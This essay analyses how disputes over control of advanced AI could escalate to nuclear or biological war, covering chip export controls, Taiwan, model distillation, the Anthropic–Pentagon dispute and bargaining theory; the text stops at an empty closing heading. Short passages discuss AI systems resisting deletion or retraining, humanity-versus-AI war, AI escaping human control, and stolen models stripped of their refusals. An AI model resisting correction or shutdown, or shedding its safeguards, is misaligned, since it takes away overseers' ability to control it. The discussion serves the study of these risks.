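# How disputes over control of advanced AI could lead to nuclear, biological or nanotechnology war

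## The question, the terms and the weapons

Governments and companies compete for control of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The strongest competition is between the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. Some writers on international security fear that this competition could end in the use of weapons of mass destruction, meaning nuclear, biological, chemical or comparable weapons that can kill very large numbers of people. The question is what steps could lead from a dispute over chips, data centres and software to a government using such a weapon, when doing so might destroy that government too, and how likely each step is.

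In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers of a race between the superpowers to build AI that outperforms people: the country doing the racing may lose, people may lose control of the AI, and the race may lead to war. They list several ways a race could start a war and several reasons to doubt that it would, and they think the effect of such AI on international relations is very hard to predict.

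### Five links

The path from an AI dispute to a catastrophic war has five links, and each of them can fail.

1. Two states fall into a dispute over control of AI. They may not want the prize equally badly, though. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, AI on a par with people is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.
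2. One of them comes to fear permanent inferiority. President Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a rival who believes this has reason to be afraid. The belief may be wrong. CNAS argues that a state with such AI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, at a bearable cost, and some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.
3. The fearful state attacks its rival's AI, by hacking, sabotage or missiles. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that hacking would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for the case where the rival's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed.
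4. The fighting comes to threaten one side's armed forces or its regime. The loss of a data centre topples nobody, so this link needs something more, such as a second and wider round of strikes. The victim may also absorb the loss, or answer in kind and stop.
5. The threatened side uses a weapon of mass destruction. It may well not. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with more than 100 drones and reportedly damaged around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Russia dispersed its bombers and did not use a nuclear weapon.

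The chance of the whole sequence is the product of five chances, *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅, where each *p* is the chance of one link given that all the earlier ones have held. If every link had a 50 percent chance, the whole sequence would have about a 3 percent chance. At 20 percent each, it would have about a 0.03 percent chance. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show that modest disagreements about the links can change the answer greatly. A person could doubt every link and still have reason to worry, since a 3 percent chance of nuclear war would be enormous.

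The product also leaves out routes to war that skip some of the links. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would raise the odds of a war over the island. That war could begin without an attack on a data centre. They also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in any crisis.

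### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches capable people on most cognitive tasks. A single system that could work competently as a programmer, a tax lawyer and a military planner would plausibly qualify. Definitions vary. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while Rendall and colleagues require performance that matches the most competent humans. They report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived, a disagreement that is probably due in part to differing definitions.

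*Superintelligence* is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that could do decades of scientific work in a few weeks, in any field its owners chose. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice, though they call it only a theoretical possibility for now.

*Control of AI* means the practical power to build, run, use or switch off an AI system, regardless of who legally owns it. For example, the United States owns no part of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but US export controls give Washington some control over Chinese AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) explains that these restrictions hold back Huawei's most important ways of expanding.

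A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did not meet this standard, since the United States still could not dictate Soviet policy in eastern Europe. People who expect superintelligence to confer a decisive strategic advantage therefore expect it to give its holder more power than the first atomic bombs gave the United States.

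A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear facilities with the stated goal of non-proliferation. SIPRI judges that the war helped normalise the preventive use of force. The war is an imperfect precedent for a strike on Chinese or American AI, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

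A *pre-emptive attack* is one a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians dispute whether Egypt was really about to attack. Preventive and pre-emptive attacks differ mainly in the time available. A government considering a preventive attack has months or years to change its mind, while one considering a pre-emptive attack may think it has hours. In the five-link path, the strike on a rival's AI would be preventive. The use of a nuclear weapon at the end could easily be pre-emptive, if a government believed it was about to lose its missiles.

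*Deterrence* means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but anyone planning to invade it has to consider that they could lose a city to a nuclear strike. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal based on the same logic, rivals would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

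Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. China, for example, may now keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, and it is developing a system to give early warning of an attack. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) interpret these steps as an effort to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

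*Escalation* is a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, India escalated its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025 by attacking Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. The escalation stopped there, and both governments took steps to avoid going further, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Unintended escalation might begin with a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, because the side under fire cannot tell which kind it carries.

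### The weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the table gives SIPRI's estimates of their warheads for January 2026. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes stored warheads that could be deployed after some preparation, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
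|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | nil or negligible | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | nil or negligible | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | nil or negligible | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the usable warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that are on high alert on ballistic missiles. These numbers are approximate and getting harder to check. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and Korda note that its expiry removed a source of official data.

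China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but SIPRI calculates that if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. China is also behind in AI, and it keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from their launchers. It therefore has more cause than Russia to worry about a rival using AI to get better at finding and hitting targets.

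Chemical weapons are also weapons of mass destruction, but they have little place in great-power strategy today. SIPRI reports that the last declared stockpiles were destroyed under international inspection in 2023. Syria, however, turned out to have kept and used some of its weapons, and there are continuing allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan and Ukraine.

"Nanobiotic" is sometimes shorthand for engineered biological or nanotechnological weapons, but it is not a standard term, and the two kinds of weapon are very different. Biological weapons are real. The Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts warn AI could help states or smaller groups invent new biological weapons.

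The nanotechnology weapons that alarm people are largely conjecture. Engineers do make useful materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across, but nobody has publicly shown a weapon made of tiny machines that copy themselves. The case for worrying about one rests on arguments about what physics allows. A single estimate of the "nanobiotic" danger would therefore misrepresent both biological and nanotechnology weapons, because it would average a documented threat with a speculative one.

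### Where AI stands in late 2026

American companies lead in advanced AI. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. In its data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months.

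Other sources describe a near tie. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a similar figure of around 3 percent in October.

The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can represent months of development. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the Epoch AI index, about 5 percent below the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's o3, released in April, had already scored 146.8, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. The lag in months is probably the better guide for a government that fears being left behind.

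The gap also seems to have widened this autumn. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scores 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). That is a gap of 18 points, up from four in January. Some of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complicated tasks. New releases also contributed, as the best American score rose by seven points in a little over a month while the best Chinese score rose by one.

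The gap in computing power is larger, and its size depends heavily on what one counts:

- In total data-centre capacity, measured in electrical power and including sites that do no AI work, the United States has 56 gigawatts and China more than 24, by the count of Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They add that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.
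- Comparing single sites, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate what one of China's largest AI data centres can do. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.
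- In the computing power of newly made chips, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, the American market leader.

The pattern suggests that China is short of good chips, not buildings or electricity, which makes chips the obvious thing to fight over.

China has more AI developers than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. An attacker would therefore have to find more targets to cripple Chinese AI than to cripple American AI, though the American targets would be better resourced.

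AI models now do much of the coding at the leading laboratories and a growing share of the research. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 percent. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) now do 5.7 working days of work each day for the average OpenAI researcher, up from half a day.

Rendall and colleagues think this may be the early stage of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. If they are right, a lead of seven months could grow. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power, which would give a rival time to respond. A rival would also struggle to tell whether the lead was growing, because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles.

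## What states and companies are fighting over

Control of AI can mean several things. A government may want the chips and electricity to train a model, or a finished model that somebody else trained. It may also want legal power over the company that built the model, freedom to use the model in war, or a share of the money. Most of these disputes begin as commercial or legal ones, and so far governments have fought them mainly with licences, blacklists and lawsuits. Some could still convince a state that it is about to fall permanently behind, which is the second step on the path to war.

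### Chips, factories and data centres

In October 2022, the United States imposed its first broad limits on China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Much of the argument since then has been about loopholes. For example, Chinese companies could buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, so in November 2023 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever it was based. The department was still reminding exporters of this rule in May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

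Renting chips abroad was another loophole, since a Chinese laboratory can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. The Commerce Department tried to stop this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

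The rule will probably slow Chinese AI developers. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

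The US government has been inconsistent, though. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its license review policy for some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Among other conditions, the buyer must be non-military and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Later an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (June 2026).

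The same hesitation appeared in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to it. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). On 24 November the department blacklisted six Megaspeed affiliates and a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

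Congress wants tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over ties to Megaspeed's former head, but returned by the end of the month after Trump vouched for him. His return strengthened calls in both parties for tighter limits (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). By 9 December Congress was on track to pass three bills as part of the annual defence act (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act covers tracking chips after sale, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on chipmaking machinery. When lawmakers moved to attach the bills to the defence act in July, Beijing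 called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Limits on chipmaking machinery may matter most for the risk of war. In an article listed in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that limits on chips restrict what China can acquire today, whereas limits on machinery restrict what it can produce for years to come. That is a good reason for an American to favour limits on machinery, but it would also make them frightening in Beijing, because a shortage that lasts for years looks more like permanent inferiority than one that ends with the next trade deal. Still, both governments seem willing to bargain over chips to keep relations calm. The White House held back a blacklist to preserve a trade truce, which it probably would not have done if it believed chips would decide who rules the world.

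### Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, as it does for most other firms that design advanced AI chips. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its best factories are still in Taiwan.

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for the island. A war there could set two nuclear powers against each other even without AI, but dependence on Taiwan's chip factories changes what each side would lose.

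Losing Taiwan would now cut American AI companies off from most new chips, perhaps for years, which gives the United States one more reason to intervene. China has less to lose, because American rules already make it very hard for Chinese companies to have advanced AI chips made at TSMC, and the November rule made it harder. A chip factory must presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless it can show otherwise, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip designers without US approval now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. If Taiwan's factories stopped, American AI would therefore suffer more than Chinese AI. A Chinese government that thought it was losing a decisive race could slow its rival with a blockade, without capturing anything.

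There are good reasons to doubt that China would start a war over Taiwan's chip factories. China buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a blockade would invite sanctions and possibly a war with the United States. An invader could not expect to run the factories, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts and engineers. Beijing also claimed the island decades before Taiwan had a chip industry. On balance, the factories seem to be a weak reason for China to start a war, though a stronger reason for the United States to join one.

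AI could also affect the fighting in a war over Taiwan. In *Red Lines*, a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, Remler (2026) points out that China cannot assert sovereignty over the island unless it can deter or defeat American intervention. He thinks AI that speeds up military decisions could shift the balance there.

### The trained model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. A cheaper but less complete way to copy a model is *distillation*, in which a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

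In September 2026 three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models since late 2024, using resellers and shared accounts to get round bans on Chinese users. The agencies describe the copying as the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

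China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

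Both sides accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. The American agencies object to the disguised accounts and broken terms of use. Normally that would be a matter for a civil court, but the agencies made it a security matter by linking it to the Chinese government and to American technological leadership. The link to the government is the weaker part of their case, since the government could have known about the distillation without ordering it. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 may explain this. Even if it is a mistake, it does not refute the general accusation, which fits what American companies report.

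By mid-October Washington had not blacklisted any company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Alibaba subsidiary was blacklisted over chips. American companies have relied on technical defences instead. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. The defences seem to be working, since one of the insiders quoted in The Business Times partly blames them for the delay to Z.AI's flagship.

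If a follower can copy the leader within months, it has little reason to fear permanent inferiority and little reason to attack. Better defences against copying make the lead last longer, which makes that fear more reasonable.

### Authority over the company

A state can also get a model by taking control of the firm that owns it. China has the clearest legal powers to do this. Remler cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work, and 2023 rules that give the authorities access to AI training data and model parameters. He admits that practical problems slow the army's adoption of commercial AI, but argues that no Chinese company is legally or politically able to refuse the Communist Party. An American planner who accepts this argument will treat any advance at Alibaba as an advance for the Chinese army.

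Democracies also take control of companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers on several continents began to run short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order in November 2025, but the court fight over who should run the company continued. A dispute over a leading AI laboratory could presumably do more damage, since Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that have little to do with advanced AI.

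The boldest American proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted Congress to authorise long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for supplies. The companies would have stayed private but depended heavily on the state.

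Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and that a declared American crash programme might well start one. CNAS supports their first point, finding that the pursuit of AGI does not yet drive Chinese AI the way it drives Silicon Valley. The recommendation was not binding. Trump's launch of the Genesis Mission in November 2025 also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but for a programme that uses AI to speed up science at the national laboratories.

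### The right to use a model in war

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted to rule out using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. These dates come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge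 to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to label it a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic was considering a further appeal (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

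In the appeals court's reasoning, a disagreement about contract terms became a question of national security. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon thought it had paid for. The majority did not find that Anthropic had done so. Unlike a missile manufacturer, an AI developer can often change how its product behaves after delivery, which gives it a form of control whatever the contract allows.

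The dispute suggests that a company's scruples are a weak barrier to military use of its AI, at least when the government can find another supplier, though this dispute was not about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Such scruples may still delay military use, and here they led to a case in open court, which could not easily have happened in China.

### A share of the benefits

Some disputes are about who profits. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. CNAS analysts criticised the policy for giving away an American advantage. The deal is hard to reconcile with the view that the chips are too dangerous to sell, because the fee does not reduce their military usefulness.

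Other countries want data centres and affordable models. Malaysia has told investors that they are welcome but may not use the country to evade export controls, and it is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips that arrived there. China offers the same countries cheap models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Remler worries that relying on these models will give Beijing leverage over those countries. Such reliance can turn a dispute over price into one over security, but only slowly, and a country that dislikes its supplier can usually look for another. Disputes over money therefore seem the least likely of these to start a war.

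### Could a company move toward such weapons itself?

An AI company could more plausibly contribute to a nuclear or biological war indirectly than by building a weapon itself. It has no obvious use for such a weapon, and trying to build one would be a serious crime in most countries. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to outlaw such efforts by private groups. Many employees would also have to keep the project secret. The closest precedent is probably Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that owned businesses and recruited scientists. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological attack failed.

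Private companies already build the missiles and submarines that carry American nuclear weapons, but the president decides whether to use those weapons. An AI company could be in a similar position as a contractor supplying software for military planning or early warning. Its mistakes could help cause a war, even though it would not choose to start one.

A state that sees a company's data centres as the source of its rival's power has a reason to sabotage or bomb them. The chips may be in a third country, as when Chinese laboratories rent computing power in Malaysia, so an attack could draw in a government that had no part in the dispute.

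A government that seized a leading AI laboratory would get its staff and computers as well as its models. Rival governments would then have to treat the laboratory's commercial lead as a military one. They would at least know whom to negotiate with, unless the takeover was secret.

A company might build a model that could help an expert design a biological weapon, and train it to refuse such requests. Someone who steals the weights can try to remove the refusals. Distillation could also pass on some of the model's abilities without its safeguards. Remler reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American models, but that figure is about safeguards in general and doesn't show that anyone copied a dangerous biological ability.

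It worries me when companies publish the weights of advanced AI models, because both states and small groups could benefit, even if nobody at the company intends harm. Better security would help prevent the theft of weights, but it wouldn't stop a company from publishing equally capable ones. Having a model is still some way from having a weapon, since the user would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

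### People against people, and people against machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity will split over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. He called those in favour Cosmists, because they see building such machines as humanity's cosmic destiny, and those against Terrans. In his scenario, the Terrans fear that artilects might exterminate humanity and know that it will be too late to resist once the machines exist, so they have to strike first. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis expected the war late this century and thought its weapons would kill billions.

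The main objection to his forecast is that states, not Cosmists and Terrans, have armies, and the two strongest states both want advanced AI. People who oppose it live in the same countries and often the same families as people who welcome it, and they can vote, sue and protest. His forecast becomes more believable if one nuclear power bans superintelligence and another keeps building it. But a war between them would be a war between states over a rival's AI, much like the one in the five-link path, with ideology as an extra motive.

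In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a war between people and AI systems. War is costly, so two sides should usually prefer a bargain to a fight. Goldstein argues that bargains between people and AGI would be unusually fragile, because neither side could easily judge the other's strength or intentions, and an AI system whose abilities were growing fast could not credibly promise to keep a deal once it was stronger.

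In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib point out that the law treats AI systems as property, which their owners may delete or retrain at will. A system with goals of its own would therefore have little to lose by resisting, and people who understood this would have a reason to shut it down first. They propose giving such systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that people and AI systems would both gain more from continued trade than from a fight.

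All of this assumes that AI systems have stable goals of their own, that those goals conflict with ours, and that the systems can act together to pursue them. If developers can train systems that do not mind being switched off, there is no opposing side to bargain with. If they cannot, the proposed rights might make matters worse, because a system that can own property can buy computing power and may eventually no longer need to trade with people.

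## Why fear of a rival's AI could make war look rational

Goldstein's worry that a fast-improving AI system could not credibly promise to keep a deal comes from an older theory about wars between states. War destroys lives and wealth that two governments could in principle have kept by agreeing beforehand to the division they ended up with. If rational governments still go to war, something must have stopped them from making that deal.

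### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon found two main obstacles to a peaceful bargain. Governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to bluff about both. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot commit to honoring the terms once it is stronger. States face this problem because no court or police force above them can enforce their promises.

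Suppose that state 1 has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, state 2 has a 60 percent chance, and a war would destroy a tenth of whatever they are fighting over. By fighting, state 1 can expect 36 percent of the total (0.4 × 0.9) and state 2 can expect 54 percent (0.6 × 0.9), so both would prefer a peaceful 40–60 split. Now suppose that state 1 is about to acquire a weapon that will raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. Once it has the weapon, it can expect 81 percent by fighting, so it will accept no less, leaving 19 percent for state 2. State 1 would willingly promise today to keep to the 40–60 split, but state 2 knows that state 1 will demand more once it has the weapon. State 2 therefore does better by fighting now, when it can expect 54 percent, than by waiting and getting 19 percent.

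Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. He imagined two states dividing a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. The whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ), where δ measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one. *M*₁(*t*) is what state 1 can secure for itself by fighting at time *t*, and *M*₂(*t*) is the same for state 2. If state 1 is the one gaining strength, bargaining breaks down when

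δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side is the growth in state 1's power from one period to the next. The right side is the amount that peace saves, which is what remains after each state has received as much as it could get by fighting. War comes when state 1's power grows in a single period by more than that amount.

The condition is simpler if the shift happens only once. Let Δ be the rise in state 1's chance of winning and *d* the share of the benefits that war destroys. If both states care enough about the future, state 2 attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. In the example, Δ is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, so state 2 attacks because 0.45 is greater than 0.1. If war would destroy 30 percent of the benefits, state 2 would attack only if the shift exceeded about 43 percentage points.

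If war would destroy at least half of what either side values, no shift in the chance of winning is large enough to make war rational, because that chance cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. An all-out nuclear war would surely destroy more than half, so on Powell's reasoning no rational government would choose one just to hold back a rival. It might still choose an attack that it expects to stay small, for which *d* is low. The argument for preventive war between nuclear powers therefore depends on a government's confidence that it can keep the fighting limited.

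Powell showed that the same reasoning applies to pre-emptive attacks. If striking first gives an advantage, a state that keeps talking lets its enemy take that advantage, which is itself a shift in power. He also considered bargaining over sources of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced AI chips are another example, since a chip sold today strengthens the buyer in later negotiations. Small concessions need not lead to war, because each one changes the balance only a little and the two sides can keep adjusting. War becomes certain only if the chance of winning jumps by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). Ordinary chip sales seem to cause much smaller shifts than this, though an intelligence explosion might cause one large enough.

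*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. A government that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and allies, which gives it some reason to keep its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be beyond such punishment. The essay puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would get such an advantage at more than 50 percent, but offers this as a personal judgement. It also argues that rivals would much prefer the leader's success to a nuclear war if the leader could somehow guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave everyone else alone.

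Better AI might make such guarantees possible. The essay suggests reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or a superintelligence that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries. Rendall and colleagues also think AGI might let states make binding commitments. But these remedies depend on the same progress that creates the problem, so they could easily arrive too late.

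### A rule for when an attack looks worthwhile

Powell's model has only war or peace, and both states know the odds. A government thinking about striking a rival's AI project would be guessing at nearly everything. A simple rule makes the guesses explicit: an attack looks worthwhile if

*s* × *b* × *L* > *r* × *N*,

where

- *s* is the chance that the attack stops the project;
- *b* is how strongly the government believes that the rival would otherwise gain dominance, as a probability;
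- *L* is the loss it would suffer from that dominance;
- *r* is the chance of nuclear retaliation;
- *N* is the cost of that retaliation.

The left side is the loss the attacker expects to avoid, and the right side is the loss it expects to bring on itself. The numbers below are illustrative, with *L* and *N* both set at 100.

| Case | *s* | *b* | *r* | Loss avoided | Loss risked | Does an attack look worthwhile? |
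|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful government | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Alarmed government | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Alarmed, but the target is harder to destroy | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| Alarmed, but retaliation is likelier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 | 20 | No |

Only the belief changes between the first two cases. With these inputs, the decision changes when *b* passes one third, even if neither country has gained any chips or missiles. Karl Mueller similarly argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that fear of a rival's disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were not technically feasible.

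The rule compares attacking only with doing nothing, although a government could also spy on the project, copy it, negotiate, or wait three months for better intelligence. It leaves out sanctions and conventional war. It treats *s* and *r* as separate, when a heavier attack would probably raise both. It also puts *L* and *N* on one scale, although many people would consider the loss of several cities far worse than living under another country's influence. And it gives no weight to anyone outside the two countries. Most of these omissions make an attack look more attractive than it is. However, a government that expected its rival's AI to escape human control would add that danger to *L*, which would strengthen the case for attacking.

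### How likely is a preventive attack?

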